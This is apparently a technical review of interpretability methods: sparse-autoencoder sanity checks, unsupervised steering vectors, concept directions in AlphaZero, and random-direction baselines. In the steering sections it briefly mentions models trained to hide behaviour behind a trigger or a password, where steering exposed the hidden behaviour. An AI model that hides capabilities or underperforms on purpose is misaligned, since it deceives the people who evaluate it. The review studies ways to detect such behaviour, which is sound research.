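Every method that minimises an average squared error gives more weight to dense regions. If a concept has strength s and occurs in a small share q of the feature vectors, leaving it out adds about qs² to the average error. Rare concepts therefore have as little influence here as they did in the Gaussian draws.

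Adding a second direction for a common concept can reduce the error more than adding a first direction for a rare one. Suppose stripes occur in 10% of inputs with strength 1, and a single stripes direction leaves an error of length 0.2 each time because black and brown stripes differ slightly. A second stripes direction that removes this error reduces the mean squared error by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. A first direction for a watermark that occurs in 0.1% of inputs with strength 1 reduces it by only 0.001 × 1² = 0.001. The second stripes direction reduces the error four times as much, so a fit with one direction left to place would leave out the watermark.

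An SAE with enough latents could in principle have both, but training still has to find the rare direction from few examples.

### An experiment with 3,200 known directions

Nobody knows the true concept directions of a real network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial feature vectors. They drew 3,200 directions uniformly in 100 dimensions. Each feature vector is a sum of about 20 of them, with random strengths:

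$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here f_i is a true direction, b_i is 1 if the direction is active and 0 otherwise, and c_i is its strength. In one version, every direction has the same one in 160 chance of being active. In the other, the probabilities have a long tail, as in real language models, and range from about one in 16 to one in 316,000.

They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so all had enough capacity. They then compared each true direction with its closest latent.

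| Design | Directions recovered, equal frequencies | Directions recovered, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With the long tail, the reconstructions from all four designs explained 71% of the variance in the data. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most frequent. Matryoshka, a design with a hierarchical structure, found slightly more directions of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

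The distribution of frequencies explains much of this. The most frequent 8% of the directions produce about 55% of the variance, and the least frequent half produce less than 1%. An SAE could leave out 1,600 true directions and do almost as well on its objective.

Three of the four designs also failed when all directions were equally common, so frequency doesn't fully explain the failures. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but came close (a cosine above 0.8) to only three of the 3,200 directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

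Alternative solutions are easy to find here. Suppose we draw 3,200 new random directions, unrelated to the true ones. For each feature vector, we pick the 20 with the highest inner products and fit the best coefficients. By a rough calculation, this explains about two thirds of the variance, because there are so many directions to choose from in only 100 dimensions. One could therefore get an explained variance of 0.67 without finding a single true direction. Korznikov and colleagues then test SAEs with frozen random parts on real language models.

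The artificial data may be harder than real activations. It has 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, or one for every 5 dimensions. In the SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B, 80 to 320 latents are active in a layer of 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 7 to 29 dimensions. Concepts in a real network are also unlikely to point in random directions. The recovery rates shouldn't be read as estimates for real models, but the experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions.

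### Do repeated runs find the same directions?

If a method recovers directions that are really there, running it again should give the same ones. SVD passes this test trivially because it has no random starting point. It returns the same directions for the same data, apart from their signs, unless two singular values are equal. On a new sample of images, directions with similar singular values can still mix. The 2023 basis method starts from the network's neurons every time, so agreement between its runs would also be weak evidence that the directions are really there.

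SAEs usually start from random directions. According to Rocchi and colleagues, who cite earlier experiments, small changes in the starting point, the sparsity, the number of latents or the training schedule can produce very different directions with about the same reconstruction error. Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss in their training runs stopped improving early, while the latents' directions were still near their random starting values. This would help to explain the variation, because two random starts in 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so latents that barely move will differ between runs.

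A direction found from several random starts is a better candidate for a real concept than one found only once, but repetition also favours common concepts. In the long-tailed experiment, separate runs would be most likely to share the most frequent directions, and a rare but real concept could easily appear in only one run of five.

Rocchi and colleagues propose checking an SAE against concepts that people have already labelled. They take directions from *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict human-defined concepts and then use them to predict the class. A good SAE should be able to rebuild each of these directions as a sum of a few of its own, with no negative weights. Only the check needs labelled concepts, and the SAE can also find concepts that aren't among them.

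The limit to "a few" directions is essential. Sums with no negative amounts form a cone, and the cone of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions almost certainly fills the entire space. Without a limit on how many directions are used, such a set could rebuild any labelled concept exactly. Rocchi and colleagues therefore measure sparsity and several kinds of alignment as well as coverage, and they argue that none of these measures is sufficient alone.

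## Can directions be found by their effect on the output?

A set of directions can reconstruct the activations well and still include many that have no effect on the later layers. Some methods therefore search for directions that strongly affect the rest of the network. These methods can work with very little data, in one case a single prompt. Derivations without a named source are this report's own.

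### Steering without a target

Researchers who steer a language model usually have a behaviour in mind. They collect texts with and without it, and add the difference in activations to the model. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for steering vectors without choosing a behaviour first:

1. Choose a prompt, an early layer and a later one, such as layers 6 and 10.
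2. Take a random vector θ of fixed length R and add it to the early layer's activations at every token.
3. Measure how far the activations at the later layer move.
4. Adjust θ by gradient ascent to increase this change, keeping its length at R.
5. Let the model write with the finished vector in place, and read the result.

For n prompts, the search solves

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_{i,t}(\theta) - h_{i,t}(0)\big\rVert^{p}\Big)^{1/q}$$

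where h_{i,t}(θ) is the later layer's activation vector at token t of prompt i. A larger p concentrates the change on a few tokens, and q adjusts the shape of the objective. With one prompt, p = 2 and q = 1, the objective is simply the total squared change.

The formula doesn't use the text that the model writes. Mack and Turner hypothesize that early layers work out meanings, middle layers form a plan, and the last layers choose words. If so, an early push that greatly changes a later layer may switch the model to a different plan.

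One vector trained on a single arithmetic prompt made the small model Qwen-1.8B reason step by step. The model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%, although the training never rewarded correct answers. Someone still had to read the outputs to find out what the vector did.

### Short pushes and long ones

For a very short push there is no need to search. Write θ = Rv, where v is a unit vector, and let J_t be the Jacobian at token t, the matrix of derivatives of the later activations with respect to θ. Then

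$$\sum_t \lVert h_t(Rv) - h_t(0)\rVert^2 \approx R^2\, v^\top\Big(\sum_t J_t^\top J_t\Big)v$$

Stacking the matrices J_t on top of one another gives a single matrix J. The best v is its leading right singular vector, the unit vector that J stretches the most. This is similar to the earlier result for the covariance of the gradients, but it uses a whole layer instead of one class probability.

The direction with the largest effect can change as the push gets longer. Suppose the early layer has two activations and a push (x₁, x₂) changes the later layer by (2x₁, x₂³). The second column of the Jacobian at zero is zero, so the Jacobian's leading singular vector is (1, 0). A push of length R = 1 produces a change of size 2 if it is along the first axis and 1 if it is along the second. At R = 2 the changes are 4 and 8, so the second axis has the larger effect.

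The example also shows why it is useful to run gradient ascent from several starting points. At R = 1, almost any starting point leads to the first axis. At R = 2, about 64% of random starts lead to the second axis and the rest to the first, so repeated runs find both.

Mack tried the leading directions of the short-push problem on one prompt in a 1.8-billion-parameter model, and they did nothing interesting at any length. Jacobians had worked better in image generators, where researchers in 2018 found about 32 interpretable directions among the Jacobian's singular vectors. In the discussion of *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack's sequel, researchers who had used Jacobians between neighbouring layers of language models said that switching to Jacobians to the final layer made little difference.

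The sequel models the response to longer pushes as well. It approximates the change at the later layer by a sum

$$\Delta(\theta) \approx \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, \sigma(v_\ell\cdot\theta)\, u_\ell$$

so that each direction v_ℓ at the early layer has a partner u_ℓ at the later one. If σ is linear, this reduces to the singular vectors, which match the true directions only if those are exactly perpendicular. A curved σ, such as e^x − 1, makes it plausible to recover directions that aren't. The sequel also reports a large gain in speed, with 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a model with seven billion parameters. In a maths model trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password, the best direction raised accuracy without the password from 3% to 23%.

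Choosing R, the length of the vector, takes some trial and error. Mack and Turner expected short vectors to do nothing and long ones to produce gibberish, but for most prompts they found a length in between that produced varied and fluent text. In a later trial with Llama 3.2 1B, researchers chose the length at which the outputs differed most from one another. With longer vectors, the model began to repeat itself.

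Mack and Turner's method can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, so that it doesn't find the same vector twice. They found this useful for getting a variety of behaviours, especially in larger models.

Another label-free approach looks for directions that must change for a language model to switch from one behaviour to another, assuming that a switch needs only a few such changes. It recovered the known causes in artificial tests.

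### Random vectors of the same length

Mack and Turner report that when random vectors of the same length as the learned ones changed the model's usual answer at all, they mostly rephrased it. They found no other length at which random vectors produced meaningfully different text. They describe this as a subjective impression and give no counts.

The result is plausible because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, it would typically have to be about 45 times as long as a vector along a useful direction to move the activations equally far in that direction. Nearly all of the change would be in other directions, which could easily ruin the text.

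The comparison is good evidence that the model responds to some directions far more than to most. It is weaker evidence that the learned vectors stand for concepts, because unlike the random ones, they were chosen for their large effects. Uniform random vectors were also a weak baseline in GPT-2, where random vectors with the data's covariance had more effect. A stricter test would show readers texts produced with learned vectors and with covariance-matched random vectors, without telling them which were which.

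### Eight hundred ways to make a model write code

Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect. In 2024, another researcher mentored by Turner started from a learned vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python. The researcher then trained a second vector to produce the same activations eight layers later while staying perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on.

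More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python. Roughly the first 700 produced next-token predictions very close to those under the original vector. Two other behaviours, answering like an alien species and setting science problems, also seemed to have about 800 vectors each.

At first sight this refutes the idea that a concept has one direction. But the new vectors were much longer than the original, about 20 compared with 7, and stopped producing code when the researcher shortened them to 7. They could all be weak versions of the same push. Suppose there is a single code direction c. For any set of perpendicular unit vectors,

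$$\sum_{i}(v_i\cdot c)^2 \le 1$$

If 800 vectors share this total equally, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or 0.035, with c. A vector of length 20 then has a component of up to 0.71 along c, and one of length 7 has a component of up to 0.25. A single direction could therefore explain the result if the model starts writing code when the component along c is between those two values.

This explanation is easy to test. About 5% of uniformly random vectors of length 20 would also have a component of at least 0.71 along c, and those should make the model write code. Random vectors of length 7 would almost never do so, which fits Mack and Turner's impression.

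Averages of the new vectors provide some further support for a shared direction. Averaging n perpendicular vectors of equal length divides the length by √n. When the researcher scaled the averages back up, they produced code, although the unscaled average of the first 20 had not.

Other explanations are possible. Eight nonlinear layers can turn quite different inputs into nearly the same output, and the search was designed to find such inputs. The model may also represent something as common as code in several ways. Whichever explanation is right, the number of perpendicular directions that affect the output is a poor estimate of the number of concepts, and requiring new vectors to be perpendicular doesn't guarantee that they differ in meaning.

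### Influential directions in image classifiers

Effects on the output can also guide a method that fits activations. In *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens (2024) start from the 2023 method that looks for perpendicular detectors, only a few of which respond to any one image patch. They add a loss that depends on the network's predictions, much like the one in their later method with direction pairs.

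The loss removes every detected concept from a patch and checks whether the network can still classify the image. If detector i has direction w_i and threshold b_i, then d_i = w_i · a − b_i is the distance of feature vector a beyond the detector's boundary. The altered feature vector is

$$a' = a - \sum_i \sigma(s\,d_i)\,d_i\,w_i$$

The factor σ(s d_i) is close to 1 for detectors that clearly respond and close to 0 for those that clearly don't. For example, with w = (1, 0), b = 1 and a = (4, 2), the distance is 3 and the patch moves to (1, 2), which is on the boundary. After altering all the patches, the method computes the entropy of the class probabilities and adjusts the directions to maximize it. If removing the detected concepts doesn't reduce the network's confidence in its prediction, the directions have missed the concepts that the prediction depends on.

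The researchers counted how many distinct annotated concepts the directions detected, averaged over all possible thresholds for the overlap:

| Network and task | Single neurons | Without the new loss | With the new loss | Gain from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, scenes | 18.26 | 28.39 | 31.53 | 11% |
| VGG16, objects | 11.86 | 11.69 | 12.11 | 4% |
| ResNet50, actions | 16.24 | 18.47 | 26.94 | 46% |

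(The gains follow from the scores. The paper gives 11.6% and 2.9% for the first two.)

Doumanoglou and colleagues used annotated concepts to choose the loss weights for ResNet18 and VGG16, then reused the ResNet18 weights for ResNet50. The largest gain was therefore on ResNet50, the one network they didn't tune the weights for. However, the borrowed weights may have harmed the old method's results more than the new method's. In ResNet50, 665 of the old method's 2,048 directions matched textures, and another 99 matched just three colours.

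With the new loss, the number of directions matched to actions in ResNet50 rose from 140 to 1,082, and the number of distinct actions rose from 73 to 120. In ResNet18, distinct scenes rose from 110 to 135, but distinct objects fell from 53 to 46. The researchers consider the shift towards scenes and actions sensible because the networks learned to recognise these.

These directions may explain less than their scores suggest. In both ResNets, only averaging and a linear classifier follow the studied layer, so some of the most influential directions are bound to be those of the classes themselves. A direction for "park" scores well because it matches an annotated scene, but it does little to explain why the network classified a picture as a park. Directions for trees and benches would explain more, but the loss seems to have reduced the number of distinct objects that directions matched in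 the scene network.

### Directions from AlphaZero's own choices

The chess program AlphaZero provides another kind of signal, because it compares possible continuations before it moves. In the published version of their study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, assume that the program prefers one continuation to another because of some concept. They take positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagree about the best move. Let z_t⁺ be the feature vector after t moves of the preferred continuation and z_t⁻ the one after t moves of a worse continuation. The candidate direction solves

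$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of v's absolute components, favours directions that involve few activations. A second version reverses the inequality, for plans that prevent something. The constraints as written all allow v = 0, so a practical version needs an extra condition, such as a minimum gap between the two sides of the inequality. The researchers also add several worse continuations, starting at different moves, to narrow the choice of v.

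One of the layers has 16,384 activations. With so many dimensions, some direction will satisfy a modest number of constraints for almost any pair of continuations, whether or not the choice reflects a concept. The evidence therefore depends on the two filters that follow.

The first filter tests whether v can be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. The researchers collect other positions in which v satisfies the same constraints, and choose as the student an earlier version that agrees with the final one on the best move in fewer than 20% of them. They train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions, and test it on the rest. Students learned faster from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, a student reached a level that AlphaZero had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations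 to reach through self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tests novelty. The researchers computed one set of perpendicular directions from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and another from the same number of positions in grandmasters' games. They kept v only if, for every k they tried, the first k directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the first k from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

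The novelty filter probably favours these candidates somewhat, because they also come from AlphaZero's games, and even a direction for a familiar concept might fit those games slightly better. For the teachability filter, Schut and colleagues state that a random v would lead to no improvement, but the teaching experiment they describe compares against random positions. Putting random directions through the same two filters would show how many pass by chance.

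Their 2023 preprint also tested whether such directions influence AlphaZero's play, using strategic themes people already knew. Pushing the activations towards a theme's direction helped AlphaZero find the right move in puzzles on that theme, and the directions that best separated the labelled positions helped most. This supports the method for calculating directions, but the newly discovered directions could not be tested this way because there were no labelled puzzles for them.

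The four grandmasters solved one set of puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and a new set on the same concepts afterwards:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The paper reports an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error can't be right if each concept counts as one observation, because whole-number changes split this way have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but much less decisive.

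The players may also have learned to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider it less likely for players who routinely look for such moves. Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random difficult positions, which would have helped to settle the question.

The concepts were hard to put into words. One included a plan to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king in order to sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage. A grandmaster called another plan from the same concept useful but "not natural". The researchers linked the concept to known ones, such as control of space, but warned that their description might not capture it fully.

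### Activations that no input produces

Searching for directions with large effects on the output may produce activations that no real input would, as may pushing activations a long way in a chosen direction. The network's response may then have little to do with how it normally works. Similarly, overwriting a program's memory while it runs may make it execute code that no ordinary input would reach.

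The code-writing vectors are an obvious concern. If the single-direction explanation is right, a typical vector of length 20 has a component of at most about 0.71 along the code direction, or 3.5% of its length. The rest is a combination of unrelated components that real text might never produce. The researcher suggested checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in the model's activations when it writes code without steering.

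The image method has a similar problem. Subtracting concept directions can make activations negative, but real activations are never negative in the layers Doumanoglou and colleagues studied, because those layers end in a ReLU.

Mack and Turner have some evidence that their vectors activate abilities the model already has. The step-by-step vector worked on problems that weren't used to train the vector. In another test, the researchers trained a small model to show a hidden behaviour only after a trigger, and the search uncovered it using ordinary prompts. The search failed to find subtler hidden behaviours. The evidence is stronger because the search doesn't aim at a particular output. Optimisation can force even an untrained network to output a chosen fact, so getting that output wouldn't show that the network had already learned the fact.

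A more direct remedy is to limit how unusual the push can be. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature vectors, the search can fix θᵀΣ⁻¹θ instead of the length of θ, which allows long pushes only along directions where real activations vary a lot. Suppose the later layer responds twice as strongly to the first axis as to the second, but real activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 along the first and 1 along the second. A search with fixed length picks the first axis. With the new limit, the largest changes that pushes along the two axes can cause in the later layer are in the ratio 0.2 to 1, so the search picks the second.

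This limit would make it hard to find concepts stored in low-variance directions, as the language of a sentence was in Qwen3. It would also make it harder to find behaviours that appear only in unusual situations, which is one of Mack and Turner's aims. A sparse autoencoder is unlikely to learn a direction that is inactive in its training data, but a search by effect can still find it. An unusual activation can help someone check what a model might do under unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't help explain an ordinary prediction unless the same direction is also active on real inputs.

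One could also look for a prompt that produces the same activations as the vector. But a search over all strings of tokens is so flexible that it may turn up meaningless text that matches, so the prompt would also have to be something a person might write. This problem mostly doesn't arise for AlphaZero's directions, because both the constraints and the puzzles come from legal chess positions.

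## Do random directions also look like concepts?

Judging a direction by whether the inputs furthest along it look alike works only if meaningless directions usually fail this test. Researchers have disagreed about whether they do since at least 2013. (Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.)

### Strokes and rotations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and a network trained on handwritten digits. For each unit they examined, they picked the held-out images that activated it most. They then did the same for random directions v, picking the images x with the largest inner product φ(x) · v, where φ(x) is the feature vector.

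The images looked equally coherent for single units and random directions. The top digits for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that meaning seems to lie in the space as a whole.

Their evidence was a few rows of pictures that they captioned themselves, and they didn't count how often a direction looked meaningful. Digits are also an easy case. There are only ten, so the images furthest along almost any direction will mostly show one or two of them, and anyone shown a row of 2s will find a stroke that the 2s share.

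Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used annotated images instead of personal impressions. For each unit, they highlighted the 0.5% of image positions where it was most active across the whole Broden collection. They then compared the highlighted area M with the area L annotated for each of about 1,200 concepts:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio is above 0.04. The layer's score is the number of distinct concepts that its units detect.

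Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognise scenes. They then used a random rotation Q to replace the units' axes with random perpendicular directions. This reduced the number of distinct concepts by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotated layer contains the same information, because the next layer could undo the rotation and classify every image as before. Bau and colleagues concluded that the units match concepts better than random directions do.

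The threshold is lenient. If a concept covers as much area as the highlighted part, a unit passes when only about 8% of the highlighted area shows the concept. Even so, most of the random directions' matches disappeared. But the score counts distinct concepts, so the loss may be partly because many random directions matched the same few concepts. The score also doesn't count directions that represent something without a label in Broden.

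The two experiments don't contradict each other. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of images per direction, while the other experiment used 0.5% of the positions in about 60,000 images, which is tens of thousands of patches. The ten images furthest along a random direction can look similar even if the direction doesn't match any concept across that many patches.

### Ten sentences at the end of a direction

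Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, counted how often people see patterns in top examples. They ran 624,712 sentences from four data sets through BERT, a language model from 2018, and represented each sentence by 768 activations from the final layer. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences. They knew which data set the sentences came from, but not whether each set was the top ten for some direction or a random selection.

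| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest along a neuron's axis | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The samples are small, so the true difference between neurons and random directions could be up to about 20 percentage points either way. But random directions clearly produce far more patterns than random sentences do.

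The patterns also changed with the data set. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs, and someone with only this data would have confidently concluded that the neuron detects songs. But the top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking out documents and business cards. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four data sets.

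Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that sentences with nearby feature vectors resemble each other. The sentences furthest along a direction can therefore be similar even if the direction doesn't represent anything. Suppose the sentences form 1,000 topics, and the centre of each topic is ten times as far from the overall mean as its members are from the centre. Along a random direction, the centres then spread out about ten times as widely as the members of any one topic, so the topic furthest out will usually supply most of the top ten sentences. Another random direction would have a different topic at its end, and so would the same direction in a different data set.

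They tested this by comparing the similarities among the top ten sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear, but both numbers are very small, so I think this supports the explanation but doesn't prove that it accounts for most of the patterns.

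Some sentences also rank near the top for many directions. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others took up 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared for 56 of the 768 neurons. These outliers don't explain the whole effect, which persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% or 10% of the sentences. Annotators also differed, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

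BERT seems to have some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each fifth. Within a single data set, a token became steadily more or less frequent for 23 to 30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This held in all four data sets for 1.9% of pairs, which would practically never happen by chance. But the test covered only neurons, so random directions might show these trends just as often.

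These results weaken any evidence that relies on top examples alone. For instance, Graziani and colleagues compared their participants' success at picking out the odd image only with chance, but participants might also have beaten chance on top images from random directions.

Descriptions written by a language model have a similar weakness. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on a latent's top passages were short and specific but predicted its weaker activations poorly. Tests that use only the strongest activations would not reveal this.

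### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much the usual scores for sparse autoencoders depend on learning the encoder and the decoder, which contains the latents' directions. They trained three handicapped versions:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and the biases learn.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that decide which inputs activate a latent stay random. The activation thresholds and the directions still learn.
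- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token. Probing measures how accurately the best latent, or the best five together, can identify a concept such as a text's sentiment or programming language, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing swaps latents' values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

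These results are for the BatchTopK design, averaged over three runs. "Matched" means the random starting values have the same covariance as the activations.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
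| Frozen decoder, matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Frozen encoder, matched | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Automated interpretability was scored by detection, where guessing gives 0.5. The fully trained version averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but no single version does so on every measure. The paper's main comparison for probing (0.69 against 0.72) comes from the frozen decoder, and the one for editing (0.73 against 0.72) from the soft-frozen decoder. The soft-frozen version comes closest on reconstruction and editing, but does worse than the frozen decoder on probing.

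In their own significance tests, across two designs and three layers in two models, full training was also significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs each, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the versions are equal.

Which part is frozen also matters. Automated interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn useful activation patterns, so good scores on these two measures are less surprising than they look. Freezing the encoder is the stricter control for these measures, and it leads to worse scores on both.

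Even so, some latents with random encoder weights have good descriptions, and the BERT result suggests why. With 160 of 73,728 latents active at a time, an average latent is active on about 0.2% of tokens. Those tokens lie at the far end of a random direction, where tokens tend to be alike. In the interpretability test, a language model has to distinguish passages containing those tokens from random text, which is easy if the passages share a topic. None of the papers tests this explanation.

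### How much can a soft-frozen direction learn?

A cosine of 0.8 leaves more freedom than the name "soft-frozen" suggests. Let s be a latent's starting direction and c a concept direction perpendicular to it. The latent is allowed to move to

$$v = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,c$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and c has a standard deviation of only 0.02. So every latent can move far closer to a concept than chance would put it.

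Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any latent can exactly reach a given concept direction. This doesn't rule out a latent having a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that direction, which may be enough for many purposes.

They also tried tighter limits:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest cosine with a perpendicular concept | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
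|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

(The second column is not from the paper, and the last row repeats the frozen decoder with uniform directions.) Even at 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a concept, about 15 standard deviations above zero. Explained variance and editing performance fall sharply only when the directions can't move at all. Much of the soft-frozen decoder's performance therefore comes from the small movements it allows, so it is better described as a restricted autoencoder than as a random one.

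The result is still a serious criticism of the scores. At the 0.8 limit, at least 64% of each direction's squared length comes from its random start, yet the automated interpretability score falls by only 0.02 and the editing score doesn't fall at all. A researcher who steers a model with one of these latents would mostly be adding a random vector, and could hardly tell this from the scores.

### Uniform or covariance-matched starting values

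The appendix repeats the frozen experiments with uniform and covariance-matched starting values. For the frozen decoder, matching the covariance raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 at layer 12, which closes a third of the gap to full training. The gains are similar at layer 19 and in a layer of Llama 3 8B, except for the JumpReLU design with matched directions in Llama. It explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance in probing, so training evidently failed.

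This gain is expected because directions along which the activations vary a lot are more useful for reconstruction. But matching the data's covariance barely changes editing (0.56 and 0.55) and only slightly improves single-latent probing at layer 12. It helps random directions reconstruct activations without making them much better at isolating concepts.

For the frozen encoder, matching makes reconstruction worse in all six cases, and at layer 12 explained variance falls from 0.48 to 0.11. This is possibly because matched encoder weights all lean towards the same few high-variance axes, so many latents respond to the same inputs. In their main results, Korznikov and colleagues used whichever starting values worked best for each version, which is sensible for a baseline that others should beat.

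### Replies and measurement noise

Shi, Li and colleagues give the most detailed published response in their September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They accept that scores can be high even when training changes the directions little, but point out that the frozen versions still contain trained parts. They also note that the editing test is informative only at layer 12, because the trained and frozen versions all score close to 0.5 at the other two sites.

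The scoring rule probably explains those values. An edit that changes nothing leaves the target fact unchanged, which is a failure, but also leaves every other fact unchanged, which is a success, so it should score about 0.5. At the other two sites, then, the trained autoencoders hardly edit anything either. At layer 12, the frozen decoder scores 0.56 and the trained version 0.72, but these scores greatly understate the difference, because the frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 is only about a quarter of the trained version's.

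Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), audited a standard set of autoencoder tests and concluded that two should not be used and that the others are noisier than researchers had assumed. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, automated interpretability was among the noisier tests. Korznikov and colleagues computed their automated interpretability score from 200 latents in a single run, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.90 may be noise, and the test could also miss a modest real advantage.

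Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing evaluation methods rather than judging sparse autoencoders as a whole. They recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design and comparing them on each measure.

A smaller experiment on the image model CLIP compared trained and randomly initialised autoencoders using images from several points in each latent's activation range, instead of only the images that activated it most. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Looking beyond the top images evidently helps to distinguish trained latents from random ones, but not in every case.

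### Tests that random directions fail

Random directions do worse when a test specifies in advance what a direction has to do. Shi and colleagues describe one such test, from 2025 work by Makelov and colleagues. It uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". The researchers replaced some activations with those from a prompt with other names, and checked whether changing only a few latents had the same effect. Autoencoders with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

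Paulo and colleagues also compared latents by their effect on generated text, using their intervention score on a trained autoencoder and a randomly initialised one in Gemma 2 9B. The trained latents scored higher than the random ones, especially for stronger pushes, and real descriptions scored higher than descriptions assigned at random. The difference between trained and random latents is between two distributions, so some random latents may still have intelligible effects. The pushes are matched for their average effect on the output, so a random direction can't fail merely because the model hardly responds to it.

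A related control is to train the autoencoder as usual, but on a network with random weights. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues with a model trained on chess moves, where the position of every piece is known. The researchers reconstructed the board from the latents' activations with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a network with random weights.

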